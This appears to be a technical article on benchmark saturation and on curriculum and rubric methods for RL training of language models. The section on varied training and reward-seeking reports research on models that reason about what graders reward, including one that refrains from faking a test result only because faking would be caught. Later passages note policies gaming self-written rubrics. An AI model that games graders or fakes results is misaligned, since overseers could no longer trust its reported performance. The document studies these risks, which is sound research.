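The same problems can still separate cheaper models. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports a test of eight models by Cline, which makes a coding agent. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold medal cutoff, at about 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5. So even after the best systems get full marks, the contest can show how much a given level of performance costs.

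Research mathematics left models more room to improve. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of ten questions basically right in the second batch from First Proof, a project run by mathematicians.

### Benchmarks retired or replaced in late 2026

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), less than five months after making it.

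A larger change came on October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, announced a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The new version replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and dropped the benchmarks GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR. The company doesn't say in the announcement whether it dropped them because of saturation, but it does say that it removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination. About 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers.

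In the new version, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download now or soon) grew from 3 points to 12. The old tests may have hidden a real difference, or the new ones may emphasize skills that open-weight models lack. The totals can't show which explanation is right.

Removing easy questions can also make a gap look larger without adding any information about the leaders. CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, lost the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models would also solve all 30 deleted problems, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. The deletion would then have widened the gap from about 6 points to 11, but the difference is four or five problems on either version. If each problem counts as one observation,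 the gap is also about one standard error on both. The shorter test is cheaper to run, but it's no better at separating these two models, and it loses information about weaker models that would have failed some of the deleted problems.

Cost separates the leaders more clearly than the overall score does. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. Computing effort also affects the score, and Opus 5.5 scored only 35 at its lowest effort setting. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore depend on how much the tester spent. Other alternatives to a percentage score include refreshed questions, the time a task would take a person, and head-to-head comparisons.

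### When saturation is good news

When a test is sound, scores bunched near the top can be a sign of success. Akhtar and colleagues cite a finding by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that small changes to the test affect results much less as a benchmark saturates. This suggests that at least some saturated scores reflect solid ability.

A saturated benchmark can still serve as a minimum standard. If the leading models score 98% on MATH-500 and a new one scores 85%, its developers have good reason to look for a problem.

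Evidence that a model has mastered a skill must come partly from the questions it still misses. A model at 84% may have mastered everything the test can fairly measure if independent experts find that the missed questions were faulty. But if those questions were sound, even a model at 99% has a weakness, and its failures may be concentrated in one subskill. Claude Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond, for example, combines 78% on the reasoning questions with 58% on the knowledge questions.

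A perfect score is stronger evidence of reliability when the test has more tasks. If n is reasonably large and a model passes n independent tasks without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. For 500 tasks, that limit is 0.6%. For the six Olympiad problems, an exact calculation gives 39%. So a test that is too easy to rank models can also be too short to show that any of them is reliable enough for work where failures have serious consequences.

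A model that has mastered a skill should also do well on new questions and other tests of that skill. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less on a test called Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. One possible reason is that ARC-AGI-3 is more prominent and gets more training effort. The article also relays a more optimistic comparison with coding, where models saturated small benchmarks such as HumanEval before becoming useful for much broader work.

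## Does choosing tasks of the right difficulty restore the signal?

Once a model solves nearly every task in a collection, its developers can look for tasks closer to a 50% pass rate, where pass-or-fail results vary most.

### One formula in training and in exams

The size of a GRPO update scales with √(p(1 − p)), as the update formula showed. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) turns this into a limit: the update can't be larger than 2BT√(p(1 − p)) if the gradient for any single token has length at most B and a response has at most T tokens. The limit is highest for problems the model solves half the time, but those problems may still produce small updates.

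Exam designers use almost the same expression. In *item response theory*, the statistics of how test questions measure ability, a person of ability θ passes a question with probability

p = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The slope of p as ability changes is a·p(1 − p). The *information* in one answer, which measures how precisely it pins down θ, is the squared slope divided by the variance of the answer:

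[a·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a²p(1 − p).

For a given a (how strongly success on a question depends on ability), a question gives the most information when its pass rate p is 0.5. A question that a model passes 95% of the time gives 19% as much information as one it passes half the time, so a test needs about five times as many of the easier questions to be as precise. The pass rate alone doesn't determine a, because success on one question may depend on ability and success on another on luck, even if both have the same pass rate.

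### Choosing which problems to train on

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced *dynamic sampling* in *DAPO*, a training recipe built on GRPO. The trainer generates a group of rollouts for each prompt, discards groups whose rollouts all received the same reward, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. An ablation added five changes to GRPO one at a time, with dynamic sampling last. Adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five. Because the other four changes were already in place, this result doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help alone.

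Dynamic sampling wastes computation because the trainer discards responses the model has already written. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.9, the model would have to generate about 1.8 groups of eight responses for each group the trainer kept. At 0.99 it would have to generate about 13, so the method wastes the most computation when saturation is worst. Kong, Guo and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that training steps with dynamic sampling took 2.33 times as long as steps with their own method, which estimates difficulty in advance.

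Their method models the chance of success as a sigmoid of the model's competence minus the problem's difficulty, which is the exam formula with a = 1. It updates each problem's difficulty with a running average of how far the model fell short of its predicted pass rate. Averaging helps because a single group gives a noisy estimate. If a problem's true pass rate is 50%, the rate measured in a group of eight has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

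After 110 steps on MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.89% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 44.09% with random sampling. Favoring problems with low recent pass rates improved on random sampling by only 0.57 points, and switching midway to problems with higher difficulty labels improved on it by 0.35. By the method's own equations, once the estimates settle, a perfectly matched problem has a pass rate of 0.5 minus the model's competence score, so the target falls below 50% as that score rises above zero.

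A running average also needs repeated visits to the same problem, which is impractical for OpenMathReasoning, a collection of more than 3 million problems. Mahrooghi and colleagues instead trained a small language model, the Selector, to predict from a question's text the standard deviation of its rewards. For each training slot, the Selector scores eight random candidates. The trainer takes the one with the highest prediction 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The Selector then trains on the observed rewards, so its predictions adjust as the policy improves.

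The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO and with Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), which predicts each question's pass rate and picks questions whose predicted rate is near a target. Accuracy is measured on 5,000 held-out problems from the same collection.

| Model | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Fewer steps for Goldilocks to match GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
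| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

The comparison is reasonably fair on hardware, because the Selector used one of the eight processors and the batch shrank to match. The gain also held across four random seeds for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the average rose from 40.3% to 44.5%.

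PCL's weaker results show why an average pass rate can mislead. In the 7B run, PCL kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks did but produced more uniform groups. Uncertain predictions may explain this, because a question that is equally likely to be trivial or impossible for the policy has an expected pass rate of 50%, but the expected standard deviation of its rewards is zero.

When the same questions come up often, tracking each question's past results can work better than predicting from the text. On Polaris, a collection of about 50,000 questions, a method that does this brought Qwen2.5-7B to 38.9%, compared with 36.0% for Goldilocks, but Goldilocks did better on the other four models.

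Another option is to give every prompt in a batch a few rollouts, keep the prompts with the highest reward variance, and generate more rollouts for those, repeating until the rollout budget runs out. With this method, from Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model reached its target accuracy in mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts. Unlike methods that need a history, this one works from the first step, which matters because the first pass through MATH brought about 80% of the total improvement for the paper's two smaller models. But a few rollouts can easily miss a rare failure. At a pass rate of 0.9, four rollouts all succeed 66% of the time.

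### Making problems harder

A trainer can also change a problem's difficulty instead of looking for another problem. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* replays part of an earlier attempt, much as failure-prefix conditioning does, but it can make a problem easier as well as harder. If one or two of eight rollouts pass, the policy starts from the opening of a successful attempt, and if six or seven pass, it starts from the opening of a failed one. A controller adjusts the length of these openings to keep pass rates near 50%, and the update applies only to what the policy generates after them.

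In software engineering, the replay repeats the earlier actions to restore the code and tools to the same state. The baseline already used dynamic sampling to discard uniform groups, so any gain is in addition to that. A 14-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's best SWE-bench Verified score in 66 hours instead of 133, and its best score was 29.5%, compared with the baseline's 27.4%. A 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268 to roughly match the baseline's best. The researchers averaged eight evaluations at each checkpoint but did not repeat the training with different seeds.

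In an ablation on mathematics, nearly solved problems contributed much of the benefit. The ordinary training score of a 4-billion-parameter model peaked after 211 steps without replay, 186 with head starts alone, and 110 with head starts and handicaps. When a fixed half of each attempt was replayed, the score peaked after 131 steps, even though this produced slightly more mixed groups per step than the adaptive controller (85.1 against 80.2). The number of mixed groups therefore does not fully measure how well a curriculum works. Like failure-prefix conditioning, the method needs at least one failure.

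In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) do without a problem collection. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer serves as the answer key. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's main reward is

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

which is highest when half the answers agree. The questions became harder over three rounds, but the answer keys also became less accurate, falling from 79% correct to 63%. A majority vote is least trustworthy when the vote is close, and those are the questions that earn the Challenger the most. The Challenger can also split the Solver's answers with an ambiguous question that isn't hard at all.

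### When half the answers are right by luck

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions about obscure facts by guessing. It passes each question half the time, so the rewards have the highest possible variance. But a correct guess involves no better reasoning than a wrong one. GRPO can teach the model the answer to one question, but little that would help with any other. Once the model has memorized that answer, its pass rate on the question rises, and a curriculum based on variance switches to another question that the model can only guess at.

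Item response theory handles guessing with an extra parameter c, the pass rate of someone with no relevant ability. The information in an answer is then

a² × [(p − c) / (1 − c)]² × (1 − p) / p.

When c = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. For a true-or-false question, c is 0.5, so the information is zero at a 50% pass rate and highest at about 81%. The table shows each quantity as a percentage of its maximum for a question that no one can guess, with the same a throughout.

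| Pass rate | GRPO's factor √(p(1 − p)) | Information if guessing never works | Information if true-or-false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.81 | 78% | 62% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 19% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 4% | 4% |

Variance differs from *learnability*, which is how much practice on a task would improve the model. Selecting tasks by variance has worked in mathematics partly because a guess rarely matches a numerical answer. It would be riskier with multiple-choice questions or an unreliable grader. To measure learnability directly, researchers would have to train on a sample of questions and check whether pass rates rise on related held-out questions.

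### What happens to solved problems

If a curriculum drops solved problems, later updates could weaken the skills those problems exercise without affecting the training score. The usual remedy is *replay*, which here means occasionally bringing back old problems. If the pass rate on one has fallen from 0.99 to 0.9, a group of eight attempts will include at least one failure 57% of the time. A failure reveals the decline and gives GRPO something to correct.

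Some curricula include a weak form of replay. Goldilocks makes a fifth of its choices at random, which can bring back solved problems, and Kong and colleagues take half of each batch from problems slightly below the model's current level. Mahrooghi and colleagues found that removing the random choices lowered accuracy only slightly, from 44.6% to 44.3%, while making half of the choices random lowered it to 42.4%. Their held-out problems were a random sample of the collection, so a broad loss of older skills is unlikely. The overall average could still hide a decline on the easiest problems, so a separate score for those would be useful.

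Selection can also change how much each problem counts. Suppose a trainer samples responses to a problem until it has four correct and four wrong ones. The GRPO update is then ½(g₊ − g₋) whatever the true pass rate p, where g₊ and g₋ are the average changes favoring correct and wrong responses. At p = 0.99, a large group sampled without balancing would have a factor of about 0.1 instead of ½, so balancing makes the problem count about five times as much.

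*Reweighting* the balanced update by a factor of 2√(p(1 − p)) restores its ordinary weight. The update is then small again, but it is steadier because it is based on four failures instead of an occasional one. A trainer who skips the reweighting puts more emphasis on removing rare failures, which may be worthwhile but is a different objective.

*Curate the Learning Signal for Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, Reinforce-Ada, which samples until it has both correct and wrong responses, balances the group, and then reweights it. The weight, 1/p, where p is the pass rate, was chosen to favor hard problems. It is 100 at a pass rate of 0.01 and only 1.01 at 0.99, so it does little to emphasize nearly solved problems. On four sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% with this method, 61.1% with GRPO, and 60.9% with the same weights but no guarantee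 that every group contained both correct and wrong responses. The differences are small, but they suggest that finding both outcomes helped more than the weights did.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

A curriculum that keeps replacing solved tasks with new kinds of task makes training more varied. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why particular traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

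Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines a *reward-seeking* model as one that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. This differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. For example, a model that decides against faking a test result because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behavior is acceptable as long as it expects that faking would be caught.

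Training on a wider variety of environments could favor reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards. As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 updates are split equally among ten environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets about 100 chances to be reinforced. With 100 environments, it gets about ten. Reward-seeking could help in every environment, so it gets up to 1,000 chances in both cases. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate after training even if it was very rare at the start.

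A trait can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small artificial policy with GRPO on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. An unrelated trait became more common when the researchers linked it to high quality and less common when they linked it to low quality. The trait could not spread if no available action showed it. Task choice could therefore affect a model's habits by changing which of them tend to accompany success.

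The same argument applies to good general skills, which are a major reason to vary training. How far it applies to a difficulty curriculum depends on the new tasks, since harder algebra problems add less variety than a mixture of algebra, programming and web browsing. There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that measures whether a model sides with its grader or another authority after being taught what each prefers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the test to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiable rewards and could not reproduce the increase in reward-seeking. The experiment covered only one model family and didn't test whether more varied training would have changed the outcome.

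### Benchmarks that follow the models

Benchmark designers can also match questions to the models' ability. Suppose two models pass 95% and 93% of a test's questions. With a = 1 in the exam formula, they would pass about 54% and 46% of questions matched to their level. If their answers are independent, the gap would reach two standard errors with about 1,130 of the easy questions, but with only about 250 of the matched ones.

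*Adaptive testing* selects these questions automatically. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that would be most informative at that level. *Fluid Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the method gave less variable and more valid results with one fiftieth of the questions. But it can only choose from existing questions, so it can't separate two models that solve them all.

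Adaptive tests place models on a common ability scale, so models can be compared over time even if they answered different questions. This works only while the estimates of each question's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) stay accurate. If a question leaks into training data, it becomes easier for newer models, and scoring them with the old value of b overstates their ability. A single scale also fits poorly when a new model is much better at some skills and worse at others.

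Periodically refreshing a test reduces the problem of leaked questions but makes results harder to compare over time. If one model scores 80% on the June edition and its successor scores 74% on the December edition, the successor may be worse or the new questions may be harder. Running both models on both editions would settle this, if the older model is still available. Otherwise, the editions can share some private questions. A hundred shared questions give a standard error of about 4 points for a model that scores 80%, so they can link the editions only roughly. Refreshing a test also doesn't guarantee that it will separate models, since scores on LiveBench are bunched together despite its regular updates.

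Some benchmarks consist of questions that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam began this way, with its creators using leading models to screen submitted questions. This leaves room for improvement but puts the models used for screening at a disadvantage. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) had people write language-understanding questions that fooled a particular model. By design, that model got every question in the first round's test set wrong, so its score can't be used to compare it with a model that had no part in the selection. Screening with several models spreads the disadvantage, but a fair ranking should still leave all of them out.

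Keeping only the questions a model fails also keeps faulty questions, and their share grows as models improve. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key and the screening model always fails those. If it solves half of the sound questions, about 10% of the remaining questions will be faulty. If it solves 90% of the sound ones, about 34% will be. Independent answer checks therefore become more important as models improve, even if question writers are as careful as before.

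## What happens when the bar rises with performance?

Besides giving a model harder questions, developers can keep the same tasks and demand more on each one. They can do this with an *adaptive threshold*, a standard for success that tightens as performance improves, like the rising bar in a high-jump competition. An unchanged response that passed in March can then fail in June, whereas adding new questions to a test doesn't make correct answers to the old ones wrong.

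### Passing every time

The simplest way to raise the bar is to require success on all of k attempts at a task, as *The Great Pretender* does for attacks. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this *all-of-k success* (often written pass^k) is p^k. Suppose one model passes each item on a test 95% of the time and another passes each item 99% of the time. Their scores differ by 4 points on single attempts, but if eight successes in a row are required, they score 66% and 92%, a difference of 26 points.

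| One attempt | All of 8 | All of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

The stricter standard spreads out scores at the top of the scale and compresses those at the bottom, where models with pass rates of 30% and 50% become almost indistinguishable. Testers can raise k again when the best models reach 99.9%, but a lower score after that change doesn't mean a model has become worse. The same model can score 92% on all-of-8 and 53% on all-of-64.

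The larger gap also comes with more noise. Separating the 95% model from the 99% model by two standard errors takes about 140 attempts per model, whether the attempts are scored singly or in separate runs of eight. If every task were equally hard for a given model, all-of-k success would only restate the pass rate in a way that makes the gap look larger.

Requiring a model to pass all eight attempts at a task measures how dependably it succeeds on that task, rather than how often it succeeds overall. This adds information when pass rates differ between tasks. Suppose one model passes every task 90% of the time, while another always passes nine tasks out of ten and never passes the tenth. Both average 90%, but their all-of-8 scores are 43% and 90%.

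Current agents are often unreliable. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three when agents must solve a task in all three attempts rather than at least one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a 27-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training raised the average pass rate by 4 to 15 points in all five business settings, but did not significantly change the chance of at least one success in five attempts. Training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve, and a standard that requires only one success hides this improvement.

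Measuring this regularity is expensive. For the 95% model, about 53 attempts give the single-attempt pass rate a standard error of 3 points. The same precision for all-of-8 success takes about 250 separate runs of eight, or 2,000 attempts. Testers can reduce the cost by reusing attempts. If c of n attempts succeed, the usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

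C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Milletarì and Kundu show that simply raising the observed pass rate to the power k gives results that are too high on average. With a true pass rate of 80% and ten attempts, that shortcut averages 29% for all-of-8 success, when the correct figure is 17%.

The usual estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single case. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, and the estimated chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience is 2.2%. The estimate would have been 20% with nine successes and 100% with ten.

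More attempts at the same tasks can't make up for having too few tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 points for the average pass rate. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a misleadingly low 2.5 points. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that attempts may also share conditions such as a prompt template or cached data. The chance that all k attempts succeed then need not equal p^k. Many published results can't support the calculation because, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often run each task only once.

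When attempts get a score instead of a pass or fail, testers also have to choose a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses a mark of 0.75 and ranks agents by the share of tasks they pass on all three attempts. The ranking at a mark of 0.90 has a Kendall correlation of 0.74 with the original, so about one pair of agents in eight swaps order.

### When every response meets every criterion

Open-ended tasks need a different kind of bar, such as a *rubric*, which is a list of weighted criteria. For a medical answer, the criteria might include giving the right dose and warning about side effects. A judge model checks each response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Because GRPO uses only differences in reward between responses in the same group, a criterion that every response in the group meets has no effect on training, whatever its weight.

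A rubric can therefore saturate one criterion at a time. *RuACT* (2026) tracked about 123,000 criterion checks, each covering a whole group of responses, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions. In 36% of these checks every response met the criterion, and in 25% none did. An independent judge that scored responses on a finer scale still found differences in quality for 71% of the saturated criteria it examined. Some of those differences may be noise, since the judge was also a language model.

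*RuACT* splits each saturated criterion into up to three finer ones and keeps those that distinguish between the current responses. The new criteria share the old one's weight, so the topic doesn't count for more than before. This change alone raised the 4B model's average on four medical and scientific benchmarks from 56.5% to 57.3%.

*MetaRubric* (2026) reports results that favor raising requirements in sequence, possibly because a requirement that is useful late in training gives a different signal at the start. Starting with the strictest rubric may therefore not be a shortcut. If no response meets a criterion, that criterion also can't distinguish between responses.

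### Deciding when to rewrite the rubric

EvoLM, an earlier method, alternates on a fixed schedule between training a model to answer prompts for 50 steps and training the same model to write rubrics for 50 steps. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, reproduced this with an 8-billion-parameter model and checked the same 100 prompts every 200 steps. Between 27% and 32% of the groups were uniform through step 800, and 44% were at step 1,000. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. The 44% figure comes from one checkpoint and has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is a warning sign but doesn't establish a trend.

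Nearly equal scores can mean that the responses really are alike, or that they differ in ways the rubric misses. A fixed schedule treats both cases the same. The researchers' own method, RACE, separates them by sorting each group of eight responses:

- If the scores differ enough, the group is informative and trains the policy as usual.
- If the scores are nearly tied and the responses are also similar in wording and meaning, RACE skips the group.
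- If the scores are nearly tied but the responses differ, RACE classes the group as badly judged. It leaves the group out of policy training and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for later work on the rubric.

RACE also keeps a running average of the share of groups with high, nearly tied scores. When that share reaches a threshold, initially 40%, training switches to rubric writing. The model writes eight candidate rubrics for each stored pair, and a frozen judge scores both responses under each candidate. A candidate's reward increases with the score gap it produces in the original direction, up to a limit. Training switches back to the policy when the average rubric reward stops improving.

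RACE adjusts its thresholds during training. It narrows its definition of a near tie when it sets aside more than a fifth of the groups, and widens the definition when it sets aside fewer. Similar adjustments steer the policy phases toward 25 steps and the rubric phases toward 12. Because the share of groups set aside tends toward a fifth by design, it is a poor measure of how many groups are actually uninformative.

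The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| EvoLM's fixed schedule | 71.3 |
| RACE | 73.0 |
| RACE, but training the policy on every group | 70.8 |
| RACE, but with fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 |
| RACE, but with thresholds that never move | 72.1 |
| RACE, aiming for phases of 10 and 5 steps | 71.4 |
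| RACE, aiming to set aside a tenth of the groups | 71.4 |

RACE scored higher than EvoLM on all eight benchmarks and used 200 rubric updates, compared with EvoLM's 500. However, in the last two rows, a different choice of targets removes almost all of the advantage. Chen and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier reports, so small differences in procedure may account for part of the gap.

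RACE kept saturation from growing but did not remove it. Throughout training, 22% to 29% of its groups were uniform, not much below the share under the fixed schedule before that schedule's last checkpoint. The average spread within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. In 95.5% of the uniform groups, every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1, so the policy was still reaching high scores as the rubrics got harder.

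### Choosing and replacing criteria

Correct answers can be used to choose which criteria to keep. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, trained models on mathematics problems with known answers and had each model write criteria for its own reasoning. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the right answer. The policy earns reward for correct answers and for meeting the criteria that count, while the rubric writer earns reward for the share of its criteria that count.

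This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on six of seven benchmarks compared with training on correct answers alone, with an average gain of 1.3 points across all seven. When the researchers removed the rubric writer's reward for useful criteria, the model gradually learned to satisfy its own rubrics. With that reward, the criteria became harder to meet and more closely related to correctness.

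For video scripts, which have no correct answer, *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when all eight scripts for a request get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes up to three replacements, and another model scores the same scripts on them before the policy update. The other criteria keep their scores. In one case, all eight scripts included every element the user had asked for, so the replacement criterion was whether the plot explained its events. One script got no marks on this criterion because it called its ghost a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

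The replacements worked best when they targeted a visible flaw. That version averaged 75.8 out of 100 on twelve fixed measures, compared with 72.0 for rubrics that never changed and 74.0 for replacements that described a desirable quality. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the final scripts, which could have favored the method. But human raters who didn't know which method produced each script also preferred the new scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the old ones in 13.

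Tian and colleagues tested the effect of a single revision more directly, using a related method that revises one rubric shared by many requests. They copied the model at a checkpoint and trained one copy with the old rubric and one with the new, using the same data in the same order. After 20 steps, the copy trained with the new rubric scored 0.79 points higher on average. The comparison covers only the first revision for each of three types of video, and it doesn't test the replacements for individual requests, which produced the larger gains.

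### Differences that don't matter

A reward for separating responses can favor irrelevant criteria. Suppose seven of eight medical answers name the right drug, and four of the eight have an even number of words. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.33 for naming the drug and 0.5 for having an even word count. A rubric writer rewarded only for spread would therefore earn more by checking for an even word count than by checking for the right drug.

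*RuACT* shows that this risk is real. Its finer criteria raised the share of response pairs with different rewards from 66% to 89%, and agreement with an independent judge of quality from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffled criteria would have looked slightly better by spread alone, since they separated 90% of pairs, but their agreement with the judge was only 53.6%, where 50% is chance.

Many criteria turn out to be bad when nothing screens them. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the initial model to check each new criterion for errors, unsupported demands and repetition. Three annotators audited the criteria for 20 medical prompts and judged 5% invalid with the check and 39% without it. The model scored 49.3 on one medical benchmark before training. Training raised the score to 53.8 with the check and lowered it to 47.8 without it.

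A subtler problem with RACE is that it orders each stored pair using the rubric that has just failed to separate the group. If the judge's small preference was wrong, the rubric writer earns reward for making the same mistake larger.

A moving bar also makes the training reward hard to interpret. In the experiment by Sheng and colleagues, the criteria became more demanding, so the reward for reasoning fell even as accuracy improved. If the criteria became easier, the reward could rise while accuracy fell. Developers therefore need a fixed test to tell whether the model has changed or only the criteria.

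### What the safeguards leave open

Freezing the judge prevents it from changing along with the policy, but also preserves its mistakes. RACE's judge has only 1.7 billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 apply the rubrics, the rubrics' average score on JudgeBench, a test of choosing between responses, rose from 35.0 to 62.2. RACE's rubrics beat EvoLM's with either judge, but the weak judge applied them much less accurately, and better rubrics may not make up for that. Freezing the judge also doesn't prevent bad criteria, because a frozen judge will apply a criterion that counts words as consistently as one that checks doses.

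Keeping the original criteria protects earlier progress. Guan and colleagues add the score on a permanent set of base criteria to the score on the changing ones, so a response that stops meeting a base criterion loses reward. But when all responses meet the base criteria, only the new criteria affect their ranking, and the permanent ones can't ensure that the new ones are important. Tian and colleagues adapted an earlier method that keeps the initial criteria and adds the new ones whose scores vary most between responses. It averaged 70.4, compared with 72.0 for unchanging rubrics, although an adaptation by researchers proposing a competing method may not show it at its best.

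RARE drops saturated criteria, so the researchers checked whether the model still met them. At the end of training, new scripts earned 96% of the available marks on the dropped criteria, but only 66% of groups had full marks on all eight scripts. Some of this decline is probably luck, because RARE drops a criterion when all eight scripts get full marks on it, which can happen by chance.

A fixed reference rubric can also guide the rubric writer. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the writer for spreading out response scores, for producing a rubric similar to a reference, and for giving advice that improves responses by the reference's standards. This helps only as far as the reference covers what matters. For tasks without a reference, a variant measures improvement by the writer's own rubric. The paper reports gains there too, but an irrelevant criterion that is easy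 to satisfy after revision can earn the same reward as a useful one.

Correct answers provide a stronger check because they come from outside the rubric. Even so, with 16 attempts per problem, about one in five unrelated criteria would exceed a correlation of 0.2 by chance. The test also needs both right and wrong answers in the same group. If the model always solves a problem, correctness doesn't vary, so no criterion can correlate with it, and the extra reward disappears at the same time as the ordinary one.

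## Can graded scores separate one success from another?

When every attempt at a problem is correct, a graded reward, which has several levels or a continuous scale, can still rank the attempts. But if nothing else varies, that ranking determines everything the model learns from them.

### Credit for parts, steps and quality

Partial credit rewards progress toward an answer, but it can't separate attempts that all earn full marks. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits hard mathematics problems into chains of sub-questions with checkable answers. Half the reward comes from the sub-answers and half from the final answer, and credit stops at the first mistake. With four sub-questions, a model that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, even if it guesses the fourth correctly. Training uses these chains only when fewer than half of the ordinary attempts pass.

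Step-level credit uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Agrawal and colleagues credit each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, standardized across the group. A step therefore gets credit for what it leads to, but if all the scores are positive, early steps also get more credit simply because more steps follow them. The researchers warn against combining the step scores into one reward for the whole solution. When they optimized such a reward, the step scores rose while correctness stayed flat.

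A quality score can distinguish among correct solutions. In the second stage of SCOPE-RL, a judge model labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking or wrong. The reward rises with the share of useful steps and falls with the other kinds of step and with length. Wrong solutions get no reward. On one problem collection, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% with ordinary GRPO, 65.9% after the partial-credit stage and 66.4% after the quality stage. On another, the figures were 53.6%, 62.4% and 64.8%. Most of the accuracy gain came from partial credit on problems the model often failed. The quality stage mainly made the solutions shorter, cutting the average on the first collection from 6,948 tokens to 5,815.

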